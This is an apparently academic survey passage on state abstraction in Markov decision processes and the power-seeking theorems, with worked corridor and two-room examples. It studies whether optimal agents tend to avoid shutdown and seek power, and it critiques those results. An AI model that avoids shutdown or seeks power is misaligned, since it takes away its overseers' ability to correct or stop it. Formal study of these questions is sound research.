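The corridor example shows that merging states with the same best action can change which policy is best. Let the reward be 4 in off, 9.8 in room A, 10 in room B, and 0 in start and the corridor, and let γ be 0.5. At start, going left is worth 4 and going right twice is worth 5. In the corridor, going left is worth 9.8 and going right is worth 10. Right is the best action in both states, so the last row lets us merge them. If the merged model gives the two states equal weight, left leads to off or room A with equal probability, and right leads to room B or back to the merged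 state with equal probability. Always going left is then worth 6.9, and always going right is worth only 6.67. The best policy in the merged model is therefore to go left, which takes the agent from start to off, although the best policy in the original model avoids off.

After the merger, the value estimate for left at start includes the rewards of room A, which the agent can only reach from the corridor. More experience doesn't correct this. A Q-learner that begins each episode at start and tries both actions equally often visits start twice as often as the corridor, and its estimates approach 5.9 for left and 5.3 for right.

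### Merging states that are only roughly alike

A small change in reward can undo an exact merger. If room B gave a reward of 0.01 instead of 0 in the partition-refinement run, off and room B would no longer be merged. Ravindran and Barto therefore introduced approximate homomorphisms in 2004. These use the same kind of state and action maps, but each reward and transition probability in the merged model is a weighted average over the state-action pairs that are merged. An approximate homomorphism exists from any MDP to any other, so its usefulness depends on how much an agent loses by relying on it.

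Let V* be the optimal value function of the original MDP. Take an optimal policy for the merged model, lift it to the original, and call the result π. Three quantities then limit the loss:

- Kᵣ is the largest difference between the reward of a state-action pair and the reward of its image.
- Kₚ measures errors in the transitions. For each state-action pair, add up over all blocks the absolute differences between the true probability of entering the block and the merged model's probability. Kₚ is the largest such total.
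- δ is the highest reward in the merged model minus the lowest.

For γ below 1, Ravindran and Barto use earlier results by Whitt to show that, in every state s,

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (Kᵣ + γ/(1 − γ) · δ · Kₚ/2).

The terms in brackets bound the error in the estimated value of a single action. A wrong transition can matter much more than a wrong reward, because it can put the agent in a state whose value is off by as much as δ/(1 − γ). The factor of 2 accounts for overrating the chosen action and underrating the best one. Dividing by 1 − γ accounts for making such a mistake at every step.

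For an example with an error in the rewards alone, suppose the reward is 1 in off, 1.02 in room A and 0 in every other state, and merge off with room A. The merged state has a reward of 1.01, so Kᵣ is 0.01, and Kₚ is 0. In the merged model, the best action at start is to go left, since that reaches the merged state a step sooner. Going left takes the agent to off, but going to room A is better once γ exceeds 0.98.

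For an error in the transitions alone, Ravindran and Barto suggest a grid in which moves in one direction succeed with probability 0.9 and moves in the other with probability 0.8, and the agent stays put when a move fails. In the two-by-two grid, let right succeed with probability 0.9 and up with probability 0.8, let the goal give a reward of 1 per step, and merge s2 with s3 as before. The average success probability is 0.85. Each pair's success and failure probabilities both differ from their averages by 0.05, so Kₚ is 0.1, and δ is 1.

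| γ | Corridor: bound | Corridor: actual loss at start | Grid: bound | Grid: highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.97 | 990 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 20 | 18.96 | 99,900 | 1,000 |

In the corridor, the bound is nearly tight for γ close to 1. The loss grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because the agent loses 0.02 at every step forever. In the grid, the bound is useless once γ exceeds about 0.91, since it then allows a loss greater than the value of starting on the goal and staying there. The actual loss in the grid is zero for every γ, because the agent needs one successful move up and one to the right from s1, in either order. As Ravindran and Barto point out, a policy depends only on which action has the highest value in each state, so a model with fairly inaccurate values can still yield the right actions.

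Taylor and colleagues tighten the transition term by accounting for how different the confused states are. Their distance d between states uses two positive weights, cᵣ and cₚ, with cₚ at least γ and cᵣ + cₚ at most 1. The distance between two state-action pairs is cᵣ times the difference in their rewards plus cₚ times the Kantorovich distance between their next-state distributions. To compute the Kantorovich distance, multiply each amount of probability moved from a state x to a state y by d(x, y), add up the results, and take the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. The distance between two states is found by matching each action in either state with the closest action in the other and taking the largest of these distances. The smallest d that meets these conditions is zero exactly when a homomorphism merges the two states, and the optimal values of any two states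 differ by at most d/cᵣ.

Their bound replaces the second term in the brackets with (γ/cᵣ)D, where D is the largest Kantorovich distance between a pair's true distribution over blocks and the merged model's. Suppose room A gives a reward of 1, room B gives 0.98 and everything else gives 0. The merged model's only error is giving one room 0.05 too much probability and the other 0.05 too little. At γ = 0.9, the older bound is 9, while the new one, with cₚ = γ, is 0.18 because the rooms' values differ by only 0.2. But both bounds still grow with the square of 1/(1 − γ), and at γ = 0.99 they are 990 and 19.8.

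Allowing approximate mergers also makes it harder to find the smallest model. In *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) give a polynomial-time test for whether two MDPs are exactly equivalent, but prove that finding the smallest model equivalent to a given MDP within a tolerance ε is NP-hard.

### Recent generalisations

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) relax the homomorphism conditions while keeping guarantees about optimal policies. In their paper, *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, each abstract state stands for a probability distribution over original states. Whatever policy the agent follows, averaging over such a distribution and then taking a step must give the same result as taking a step in the abstract model and then averaging. The abstract rewards must also be the averaged rewards.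 The value of an abstract state is then the average value of the original states it stands for.

The new conditions permit some mergers that no homomorphism allows. Suppose both actions in the corridor lead to room A or room B with equal probability, and the reward is 5 in room A and 0 in room B. No homomorphism merges these rooms, but the new conditions allow an abstract state that means "either room, with equal probability" and has a reward of 2.5.

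Zhao and colleagues conclude that a policy is optimal in the original MDP exactly when its abstract counterpart is optimal. But optimality in the abstract model guarantees optimality in the original only if every original state has positive weight in some abstract state, a condition they don't mention. In the corridor example, an abstract model whose only state represents off satisfies their definition. Every policy is optimal in that model, including those that are not optimal at start in the original MDP.

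*Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) merges states that lie at different distances from a reward. In a hallway ten squares long, a homomorphism generally can't merge the squares, because some are closer to the exit than others. A realizable abstraction can treat the hallway as one state if, for each abstract action and from every square where the agent can enter, some policy inside the hallway does at least as well as the abstract model predicts. The condition allows a tolerance of α for the reward collected inside and β for the discounted probability of leaving for each neighbouring block. Abstract transitions may depend on which block the agent came from, since that affects where it enters.

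If the abstract model is also optimistic, meaning that it never undervalues what the agent can do, carrying out its optimal policy is nearly optimal in the original. Cipollone and colleagues prove that every MDP homomorphism gives an abstraction of this kind with α and β both zero, and that some such abstractions don't come from any homomorphism. But their guarantee is even more sensitive to the discount rate. With rewards between 0 and 1, three abstract states, a discount rate of 0.95 at both levels, α = 0 and β = 0.01, the bound on the loss is 240, although no policy can be worth more than 20. The bound can be tighter if the abstract model has a lower discount rate, which requires the agent to change blocks slowly and collect rewards rarely.

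*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) allows states to be partly merged. Each state-action pair maps to abstract pairs with certain probabilities, and one parameter controls how much information the mapping keeps. Rosas proves that the error in the estimated optimal values is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of a learning error and an abstraction error. The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the abstract problem, and the abstraction error measures how different the merged states are. The agent should therefore refine its abstraction once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error, because further practice with the same abstraction gains little. In small test environments, the method came close to optimal performance with much less information about states and actions.

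Rosas also compresses the actions, because equivalent actions can have different names in different states. In walking, "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left is planted and the left leg when the right is planted. Merging states while keeping the action names fixed can't represent this, which is also why bisimulation failed on the grid.

### A merged model covers only some goals

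The mergers in this section depend on the reward function. In bisimulation, transitions can separate states only after a difference in rewards has separated some others. Suppose we run partition refinement on an MDP without rewards, starting with all the states in one block. Every action leads from every state into that block with probability 1, so the block is stable and the algorithm stops with all the states merged. If the merged model has to work for every possible reward function, each state must start in its own block and no states merge.

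If a set of blocks satisfies the transition condition, it is a bisimulation for every reward function that is constant on each block. To cover a family of goals, we can therefore group states that have equal rewards under every goal in the family, then split these groups until they satisfy the transition condition.

For instance, consider all the reward functions that pay the same in both rooms. The algorithm merges the rooms and leaves the other three states alone. The merged model then gives an exact prediction for the whole family: an optimal agent strictly prefers off at start exactly when

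r(off) > (1 − γ) · r(corridor) + γ · r(room).

Now suppose room A gives a reward of 5, room B 0 and off 4, with γ at 0.9 and no reward in start or the corridor. Averaging the rooms' rewards gives 2.5, and since 4 is greater than 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, the merged model predicts that the agent goes to off. But the agent can choose room A, and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 is greater than 4, so it enters the corridor. The error bound doesn't help here, because with Kᵣ at 2.5 the bound allows a loss of 50, the value of receiving 5 at every step forever.

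The same limit appears when an agent only gets partial observations. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) bounds the error of models that merge situations an agent can't tell apart by its observations. In the Tiger problem, a standard test case, the agent faces two doors and receives a penalty of 100 for opening the one that hides a tiger. The reward depends on where the tiger is, which the sequence of observations doesn't reveal, so the bound becomes vacuous. When the reward depends only on what the agent can observe, an exact merger preserves the value.

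If we don't know an agent's goal, we can use a merged model to predict its behaviour only to the extent that the possible goals give merged states the same reward. This assumption can be reasonable if we know something about the goals, such as that they concern the dishes in a kitchen and not the wallpaper. It is a poor assumption if each state's reward is drawn independently from a continuous distribution, because two states then have equal rewards with probability zero.

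One can also estimate from other tasks which distinctions matter. Walsh and colleagues solve a sample of tasks, keep every feature that is relevant in at least one of them, and ignore the rest in new tasks. They warn that this may omit a feature the agent needs if the sample is small or the new task is rare. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likewise develops abstractions whose guarantees are relative to a distribution of tasks and so depend on which goals that distribution makes likely.

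## How do the power-seeking theorems use symmetry?

The power-seeking theorems cover every reward function on an environment's states, including those that give every state a different reward. Without merging any states, Turner and colleagues compare the options that two actions leave open, then count how many permuted versions of each reward function favour one action over the other.

### Options as visit distributions

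To compare options without mentioning rewards, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by where it takes the agent. The visit distribution of a policy from a state s has one number for each state s′, the expected discounted count of visits:

f(s′) = Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s′ at step t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

In the corridor example with γ = 0.9, a policy that goes to the off state has a visit distribution of 1 for start and 9 for off. A policy that goes to room A has 1 for start, 0.9 for the corridor and 8.1 for room A. Both distributions sum to 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

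The value of a policy is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward of its state. If off gives 10, room A gives 5 and the other states give 0, the two policies are worth 90 and 40.5. F(s) is the set of visit distributions that deterministic policies can produce from s. It therefore covers everything the agent can do from s, and the optimal value is the highest value of any member. F(start) has three members, F(corridor) has two and F(off) has one.

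A visit distribution is non-dominated if, for some reward function and discount rate, it is strictly better than every other visit distribution available from the same state. Suppose an agent can stay in either of two adjacent states or alternate between them. Alternating is dominated because its value is a weighted average of the values of staying in each state, so it is never better than both. Every reward function has an optimal visit distribution that is non-dominated, so we can ignore the dominated ones when calculating optimal values.

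### A left room and a richer right room

Turner and colleagues' main example is an environment with eight states. States L0, L1 and L2 make up the left room, and R0, R1 and R2 make up the right room. Each state has one action for each possible next state.

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| start | L0, R0, terminal |
| L0 | L1, L2 |
| L1 | L1, L2 |
| L2 | L1 |
| R0 | R1, R2 |
| R1 | R1, R2 |
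| R2 | R1, R2 |
| terminal | terminal |

The rooms differ only in that the agent can stay in R2 but must leave L2 at once. From L1 it can stay put or alternate between L1 and L2. From R1 it can stay put, alternate between R1 and R2, or move to R2 and stay there.

Swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns the two options from L1 into two of the three options from R1. In Turner and colleagues' terms, F(R1) contains a copy of F(L1). In general, one set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if some permutation that only swaps pairs of states or leaves states in place maps the second set into the first. Applying such a permutation twice restores the original order, and the proof depends on this.

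The swap is not an automorphism, because the agent can stay in R2 but not in L2. The only automorphism that rearranges the environment's states swaps R1 with R2, which doesn't help us compare the left room with the right.

### The POWER formula

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by the optimal value of a state, averaged over a distribution of reward functions and adjusted in two ways:

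POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − r(s)].

The formula subtracts r(s) because the agent has no control over the reward for its current state. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. One action counts as more POWER-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The terminal state then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. R1 has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws, since the agent can settle in whichever of R1 and R2 pays more. The POWER of L1 is

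(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ),

which is about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. It is lower than the POWER of R1 because the agent can visit L2 only every other step. In the corridor example, the corridor has a POWER of 2/3 and off has 1/2, so going right from start seeks POWER.

These figures depend on the distribution. If we are certain that only the terminal state gives a reward, that state has the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues permute the rewards to get a conclusion that doesn't depend on the choice of distribution.

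### One swap turns left into right

Let φ be the permutation that swaps L0 with R0, L1 with R1, and L2 with R2, and let φr be the reward function r with its rewards moved in the same way. Let Left be the set of visit distributions from start for policies that go left there, and Right the set for policies that go right. Left has four members, and φ maps them to four of the six members of Right.

Write v(F, r) for the highest value that any option in F has under r. If going left is strictly better under r, then

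v(Right, φr) ≥ v(φLeft, φr) = v(Left, r) > v(Right, r) ≥ v(φLeft, r) = v(Left, φr).

Both uses of ≥ hold because Right contains φLeft. The first equality holds because moving the visits and the rewards in the same way doesn't change their combined sum. The last equality holds for the same reason, since applying φ again turns φLeft back into Left. The strict inequality is the assumption that left is better under r. So right is strictly better under φr.

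For example, let γ be 0.9, and let the rewards be 10 in L1, 5 in R1, 8 in R2 and 0 elsewhere. Going left is worth 81 and going right is worth 64.8. After the swap, the rewards are 10 in R1, 5 in L1 and 8 in L2. Going right is worth 81, but going left is worth 53.3 because the agent can't stay in L2.

The argument doesn't work in the other direction. If R2 has reward 10, L2 has reward 9 and everything else has reward 0, going right is better both before and after the swap.

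### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues describe the next step as a vote among the permuted versions of a reward function. In this example, those are all the distinct versions produced by rearranging its eight rewards, and together they form its orbit. A version counts as a vote for left if left is optimal and right is not, and as a vote for right in the opposite case. Any other version counts for neither. The swap φ pairs each vote for left with its own vote for right, so right gets at least as many votes as left. "Most reward functions favour right" means that this holds in every orbit.

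The result therefore holds even when left and right are better under equally many versions of a reward function. For example, a reward function that gives 1 in one state and 0 in the others has eight versions, one for each state. Left is better under the three versions that reward L0, L1 or L2, right is better under the three that reward R0, R1 or R2, and neither is better under the other two. In the orbit of the reward function that gives 10 in R2 and 9 in L2, right is better under more versions than left, because there is at least one pair of versions in which right is better under both.

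The same counting argument works for distributions over reward functions. Permuting a distribution changes which states are likely to have high rewards, and each permuted distribution counts toward the action that is more likely to be optimal under it. If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves the distribution over reward functions unchanged. The orbit then has only one member, so right must be at least as likely to be optimal as left.

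The theorems compare alternatives in pairs. For most distributions, the terminal state has no more POWER than L1, and for most distributions, L1 has no more than R1. But these two majorities may consist of different distributions, so it doesn't follow that most distributions rank all three states in this order.

### Proposition 6.9: the result for every discount rate

The general result for discounted reward is Proposition 6.9. Let a and a′ be two actions in a state s, and suppose that the visit distributions of policies that take a in s contain a copy of the visit distributions of policies that take a′. Two conclusions then hold for every γ from 0 to 1, where the end points are limits:

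- If the agent can never return to s after taking a′, then a seeks at least as much POWER as a′ under most distributions with bounded rewards.
- If the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking a or a′ in s, or an action with the same transition probabilities as one of them, then most reward functions favour a over a′.

If some non-dominated option through a is not a copy of an option through a′, the reverse claims are false for γ strictly between 0 and 1. In the example, this extra option is to go to R0, then R2, and stay there.

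The condition on routes in the second conclusion is necessary. Suppose we add an action at start that leads straight to R1. Going right still offers copies of everything that going left offers. But if only R1 gives a reward, the shortcut is now better than going right. Among the eight versions with a single reward of 1, going left is still best in three, while going right is now best in only two.

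The permutation in Proposition 6.9 must map every course of action that begins with a′ to one that begins with a and has the same timing. The reverse is not required, since a may allow more courses of action. The permutation must also leave the agent's other options unchanged. These conditions are weaker than those for an automorphism, which must preserve every transition in both directions, but Turner and colleagues still call the required symmetries "hard-to-satisfy".

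The corridor example doesn't satisfy it. The agent reaches off in one step and a room in two, so no rearrangement of states turns the visit distribution for off into one for a room. The conclusion turns out to be false as well. At γ = 0.5, going left from start is better exactly when

r(off) > ½ · r(corridor) + ½ · (the higher of the two rooms' rewards).

A reward function whose five values are 10, 10, 8, 0 and 0 has 30 distinct permuted versions. The agent should go to off in 16 of them and enter the corridor in 14, so shutdown is optimal more often. For any other discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, replacing the 8 with a number close enough to 10 gives the same count.

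Adding a countdown state between start and off, so that shutdown also takes two steps, reverses this. Swapping the countdown with the corridor and off with room A now maps the only option on the left to one of the two options on the right. Proposition 6.9 therefore applies, and most reward functions favour the corridor at every discount rate. So with discounting, the conclusion about shutdown can depend on a single waiting step.

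### Theorem 6.13: the result for average reward

If the agent maximises average reward, timing doesn't matter, because average reward depends only on the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. Turner and colleagues call these shares a recurrent state distribution. It is the limit of (1 − γ) times the visit distribution as γ approaches 1. In the corridor example, there are three recurrent state distributions from start: all the time in off, all in room A, or all in room B.

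In the environment with two rooms, the agent can spend its time in six ways. It can spend all its time in L1, R1, R2 or the terminal state, or split its time equally between L1 and L2 or between R1 and R2. The split between R1 and R2 is dominated.

Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of recurrent state distributions, D and D′, that are available from the same state. It has two conditions:

- D contains a copy of D′.
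- The distributions in D and D′ share no states with any non-dominated distribution outside both sets.

Then, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises average reward does at least as well by ending up in D as by ending up in D′. If D includes a non-dominated distribution that is not a copy of one in D′, the reverse claim is false. The second condition ensures that a permutation can exchange the rewards of D and D′ without changing the value of ending up anywhere else.

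Here the permutation has to match only the places where the agent can settle, not the routes to them, the number of steps or the rewards along the way. Swapping the off state with room A therefore qualifies, even though one is a single step from start and the other is two. In the environment with two rooms, swapping the terminal state with R1 also qualifies.

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to single states. If the agent can reach at least two states where it can stay forever, then for any one of them, most reward functions favour ending up elsewhere. If there are at least three such states, the reverse is false.

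The corollary concerns where agents end up, not which states they pass through. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can idle in the centre of a room. The corollary implies that the robot tends not to stay there forever, but it may well cross the centre on its way elsewhere. An agent can't leave a terminal state, however, so an agent that ends up elsewhere must never have entered it. This is how the corollary yields a conclusion about shutdown.

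The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man. Turner and colleagues consider a position in which the player dies by going left but can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes by going another way. They keep the game's rules, treat "game over" as a terminal state, and let the reward function vary. For most reward functions, not going left is then optimal under average reward.

Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is continuous in γ, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER at γ = 1 under some distribution also does so at discount rates close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding question about optimal actions to future work. For a single reward function, how close γ must be to 1 depends on the rewards. With a reward of 10 for off and 11 for room A, the threshold was about 0.91, but if room A's reward is 10.1, it rises to about 0.99. The count of 16 to 14 shows that no single discount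 rate below 1 is high enough for every orbit.

### From one half to three quarters

Turner and colleagues prove only that the favoured side gets at least half the votes. They asked whether the majority must be larger when many permutations, rather than one, satisfy the theorem's conditions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that it must, provided the permutations produce different results.

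In the environment with two rooms, the agent can stay forever in any of four states: the terminal state, L1, R1 and R2. If ending up in the terminal state is strictly best under some reward function, exchanging that state's reward with that of L1, R1 or R2 gives three new reward functions. Under each of them, the agent does better to avoid the terminal state. The three are distinct because a different one of the four states has the highest reward in each. Two different starting reward functions can't lead to the same result, because undoing the exchange recovers the original.

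Therefore, excluding ties, at least three quarters of the members of every orbit favour avoiding the terminal state under average reward.

If the agent can stay forever in any of n other states, the share is at least n/(n + 1). In the corridor example, n is 2, so the share is at least two thirds, which matches four of the six rows in the first table of permuted rewards. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. They also extend the counting argument beyond optimal policies to any decision procedure that can be redirected by permuting its inputs.

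Like the original vote, this count weights every permuted version equally, so it makes no difference to a designer who can reliably give "off" the highest reward.

### Seeking POWER can be a detour

Optimal agents don't always seek POWER, even though POWER is an average of optimal values. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in a small environment with independent, uniformly distributed rewards and γ = 1. Going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but north is optimal with probability 1/3 and north-east with probability 2/3. The agent can reach every non-dominated resting place available after going north-east by going north instead, but for most reward functions going north is a detour. POWER measures how much the agent can get on average across reward functions, not how often an action is the best way to get it.

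An action that seeks more POWER can be less likely to be optimal, as on a one-way street with five parking spaces. At each space except the last, a car can stay or drive on to the next, and it can't turn back. At the last space it can only stay. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the first space has a POWER of 5/6, the average of the best of five draws, and the second has 4/5, so staying at the first space seeks more POWER than driving on. But staying is optimal only if the first space has the highest reward of the five, which has a probability of 1/5. Driving on is optimal in the other cases, even though it gives up the option of parking in the first space.

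The two measures agree when the agent must choose between branches that lead to separate sets of resting places, and one set contains a copy of the other. The branch with the larger set then tends both to be optimal under average reward and to have more POWER. The street example doesn't meet this condition, because a car that waits at the first space can still reach all the others later. A choice between permanent shutdown and continued operation does meet the condition if the model is deterministic and the agent has somewhere else to stay.

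### Do realistic environments have these symmetries?

Randomness is a more serious problem for Theorem 6.13. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness in the transitions can make its conditions hard to satisfy, and they hope later results will cover sets of outcomes that are only approximately similar.

In the noisy version of the corridor, the agent can reach room A with a probability of at most 0.9 and room B with a probability of at most 0.7. It can still guarantee that it ends up in off, but not that it ends up in a particular room. No permutation turns certainty of one state into a mixture of two, so the theorem doesn't apply.

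Its conclusion is also false here. Suppose one state gives a reward of 0 and every other state gives 1. This reward function has five permuted versions. If the 0 is in off, the agent should enter the corridor. If it is in room A, off gives 1 and the corridor gives at most 0.7 on average. If it is in room B, off gives 1 and the corridor gives at most 0.9 on average. The versions with the 0 in start or the corridor are ties. Shutdown is therefore strictly better in two versions and the corridor in only one. Shutdown has this advantage because it is the only sure way to avoid a bad room.

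In online discussion of the theorems, critics objected that realistic models may lack the required matches for this reason. One example was a version of Pac-Man with a randomly moving ghost. Walking into a ghost leads to one final screen with certainty, but a player who survives can't be certain of reaching any particular final screen. Critics also complained that there was no simple description of the environments the theorems cover, which makes it hard to tell how many realistic models qualify.

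Defenders replied by listing environments where they thought the reasoning applies, including the original Pac-Man, tic-tac-toe, a room with a breakable vase, and SafeLife, a grid game in which an agent can irreversibly destroy patterns of cells. They took this list as evidence that most of the environments people think about have the right structure. Turner and colleagues' paper gives this some support. Reinforcement learning environments are often spatially regular and have several independent features. For instance, if a robot can move reliably among three similar rooms, its possible resting places fall into three matching sets, one for each room.

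The defenders' reply is convincing for deterministic models under average reward. In these models, any two states where the agent can stay forever match each other, whatever surrounds them, so the corollary needs very little symmetry. The reply is much less convincing for noisy models. The noisy corridor has the same states and shutdown option as the original, but changing a few probabilities reversed the majority in one orbit. To apply the theorem to a realistic environment, one would have to show that the agent can bring about some other long-run outcome as reliably as its own shutdown.

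## What can still be proved if only transition-preserving symmetries are allowed?

The power-seeking theorems count every permutation of a reward function, whether or not it preserves the environment's transitions. If we count only the permuted versions that an automorphism can produce, the results that remain follow from two published definitions, Ravindran's automorphisms (without the condition on rewards) and the majority vote of Turner and colleagues. Neither work combines the two. The closest published criticism seems to be Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which raises a similar doubt with a different argument.

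### Two versions instead of six

In the corridor example under average reward, the rewards are 10 in off, 5 in room A and 0 in room B. Of the six permutations of these rewards, four make the corridor optimal and two make off optimal. The only automorphism that rearranges states swaps the two rooms, so it groups the six permutations into pairs.

| Pair of versions (off, room A, room B) | Optimal choice at start |
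|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 and 10, 0, 5 | off in both |
| 5, 10, 0 and 5, 0, 10 | corridor in both |
| 0, 10, 5 and 0, 5, 10 | corridor in both |

Each pair is an orbit of the automorphism group. The original rewards belong to the first pair, and both of its members favour off, so there is no majority for the corridor within that orbit. The four-to-two majority appears only when all three pairs are counted together, and no automorphism maps a member of one pair to a member of another.

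The same thing happens if all five states have different rewards. The 120 versions then form 60 pairs. In 40 pairs both versions favour the corridor, and in the other 20 both favour off.

Turner and Tadepalli have a version of the vote that can express this restriction. They specify a set of reward functions and allow a permutation only if its result is also in the set. If the set contains only the first pair, no allowed permutation redirects the agent from off to the corridor. The agent's choice is then not retargetable, so their theorem gives no majority for the corridor.

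Thorstad's example uses the environment with a left and a right room. The reward is 3 in the terminal state, 2 in L1 and L2, 1 in R1 and R2, and 0 elsewhere, so the agent shuts itself down. Swapping the 3 with a reward in one of the rooms would make the agent go to that room instead. Thorstad calls such facts "motivationally inert", because the agent maximises the values it has and not their permutations. If only automorphisms are allowed, the orbit contains only the original reward function, because the only automorphism that rearranges states swaps R1 with R2, which have the same reward.

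### Why every orbit is unanimous

These examples are instances of a general result. Let s be a state that every automorphism leaves in place, and let D and D′ be two sets of visit distributions available from s. Suppose every automorphism maps D to itself and D′ to itself, though it may rearrange their members. As before, v(D, r) is the highest value that any option in D has under the reward function r. Then for every automorphism φ,

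v(D, φr) = v(φD, φr) = v(D, r).

The first equality holds because φD is the same set as D. The second holds because φ moves the visits and the rewards in the same way. Both equalities also hold for D′. So if D is better than D′ under r, it is better by the same margin under every member of r's orbit. The proof works for any discount rate below 1, and for average reward if we use recurrent state distributions.

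In the corridor example, D contains the two visit distributions that pass through the corridor, and the swap exchanges them. D′ contains the one that leads to off. The automorphism must fix s because otherwise it would relate the choice at s under r to the choice at another state under φr.

So D can have a majority in every orbit only if no reward function makes D′ strictly better, because the whole orbit of such a function would favour D′. No such function exists exactly when every member of D′ is either a member of D or a weighted average of members of D. Otherwise, by a standard theorem about convex sets, some reward function gives a member of D′ a higher value than anything in D.

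Shutdown in the corridor example doesn't meet this condition in either direction. A reward of 1 in off and 0 elsewhere favours off, and a reward of 1 in room A and 0 elsewhere favours the corridor. Automorphisms therefore don't establish a tendency either towards or away from shutdown.

When one set of options includes the other, we can make a prediction without permuting anything. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) proves this for decision trees with a finite set of outcomes. Each tree offers the agent a set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). If one tree offers all of another tree's lotteries and at least one more, an agent with unknown goals is strictly more likely to choose the first, because it can never do worse there and does better for some range of goals.

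Tarsney applies this to survival. An agent that survives could usually still bring about roughly the outcome its destruction would have produced, by doing nothing. He acknowledges that this is somewhat idealised. The argument doesn't fit the corridor example, where the off state has its own reward and an agent in the corridor can't reach it.

Suppose we add a third action in the corridor that leads to off. Under average reward, entering the corridor is then at least as good as going straight to off. This result about keeping options open holds for all rewards, so it needs no assumption about which goals are likely. But the agent can still shut itself down later, and may well do so. With discounting, the detour lowers the agent's return if off is the best place to stay and gives more reward than the corridor.

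### Options that automorphisms exchange

Automorphisms can support a prediction when they exchange the agent's options. Suppose an agent at s must choose one of n options, each a set of visit distributions. We call the options interchangeable if, for any two of them, some automorphism fixes s, maps the first option to the second and permutes the rest among themselves.

We also need to assume that the reward function is drawn at random from a distribution that is invariant under these automorphisms, which means that applying one of them to the draw doesn't change the distribution. If ties have probability zero, each option is optimal with probability 1/n.

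To prove this, let φ map option i to option j. Since v(φO, φr) = v(O, r) for every option O, option i is best under r exactly when option j is best under φr. φr has the same distribution as r, so options i and j are equally likely to be best. This holds for every pair, and the n probabilities add up to 1, so each is 1/n.

An optimal agent therefore avoids any given option with probability (n − 1)/n. For example, suppose the state start leads in one step to any of ten absorbing states, one of which is off. Every rearrangement of the ten is an automorphism, so the agent avoids off with probability 9/10, at any discount rate above zero. This prediction of shutdown avoidance uses only transition-preserving symmetries.

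However, the same result holds for states other than shutdown. If one of the other nine states is a kitchen, the agent avoids it with probability 9/10 too. The result also extends to groups of states. If three of the ten states are in one building and seven in another, the agent ends up in the second building with probability 7/10. The agent is more likely to end up in the larger group, as in the power-seeking theorems, but only because each state in that group is interchangeable with each state in the smaller one. If the agent had to pass through a lobby to reach the seven, they would no longer be interchangeable with the three.

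If options can tie, the weaker result is that each option is optimal with probability at least 1/n, and what the agent does depends on how it breaks ties. For example, if all ten states always have equal rewards, every option is always optimal.

If the agent also has options outside the group, and one of these is best with probability q, each of the n interchangeable options is best with probability (1 − q)/n. In the corridor example, the agent goes to each room with probability (1 − q)/2, where q is the probability that it goes to off. Automorphisms place no restriction on q. For any p between 0 and 1, suppose the reward is 1 in off and 0 elsewhere with probability p, and otherwise 1 in both rooms and 0 elsewhere. Swapping the rooms changes neither reward function, so the distribution is invariant, and an optimal agent goes to off with probability p.

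### Matches that work in one direction

Proposition 6.9 requires only a one-way match, in which one action may offer more than the other. With discounting, the corridor example lacks even a one-way match. Counting the states also shows this. A policy that goes to off visits two states, while a policy that goes through the corridor visits three. A permutation rearranges the numbers in a visit distribution but can't change how many are above zero.

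The countdown state before off makes a match possible, but swapping the countdown state with the corridor and off with room A is still not an automorphism. The corridor leads to room B, so an automorphism would require the countdown state to lead to room B too, but it leads only to off.

More generally, if an automorphism fixes state s and maps action a′ to action a, it maps the policies that begin with a′ one-to-one onto the policies that begin with a. It can therefore show that the two actions offer equivalent options, but not that one offers more. Any argument that an action is favoured because it offers extra options must use a permutation that is not an automorphism, unless one set of options includes the other.

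A one-way match still proves that, in this environment, the corridor is better under φr whenever the countdown is better under r. If the distribution over reward functions is invariant under this one swap, the corridor is at least as likely to be optimal as the countdown. We don't have to assume that all permutations of a reward function are equally likely. But invariance under the swap is still an assumption about goals, and it is false if, for instance, designers are more likely to assign a high reward to off than to room A.

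Under average reward, only the list of states where the agent can settle matters: off, room A and room B. All six permutations of these states preserve the list, but only two preserve the transitions, so one can reasonably object that requiring automorphisms is too strict for an agent that maximises average reward. The proof of the 1/n result also works for the list, with n equal to 3, so the agent avoids off with probability 2/3. This requires the distribution over rewards to treat off and the two rooms alike, whereas the automorphism version only requires it to treat the two rooms alike.

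Tarsney also studies one-way matches. He shows that if the distribution over goals is permutation-invariant, an agent is at least as likely to choose a set of lotteries that contains a permuted copy of another set as to choose that other set. The extra lotteries don't always make the agent strictly more likely to choose the larger set.

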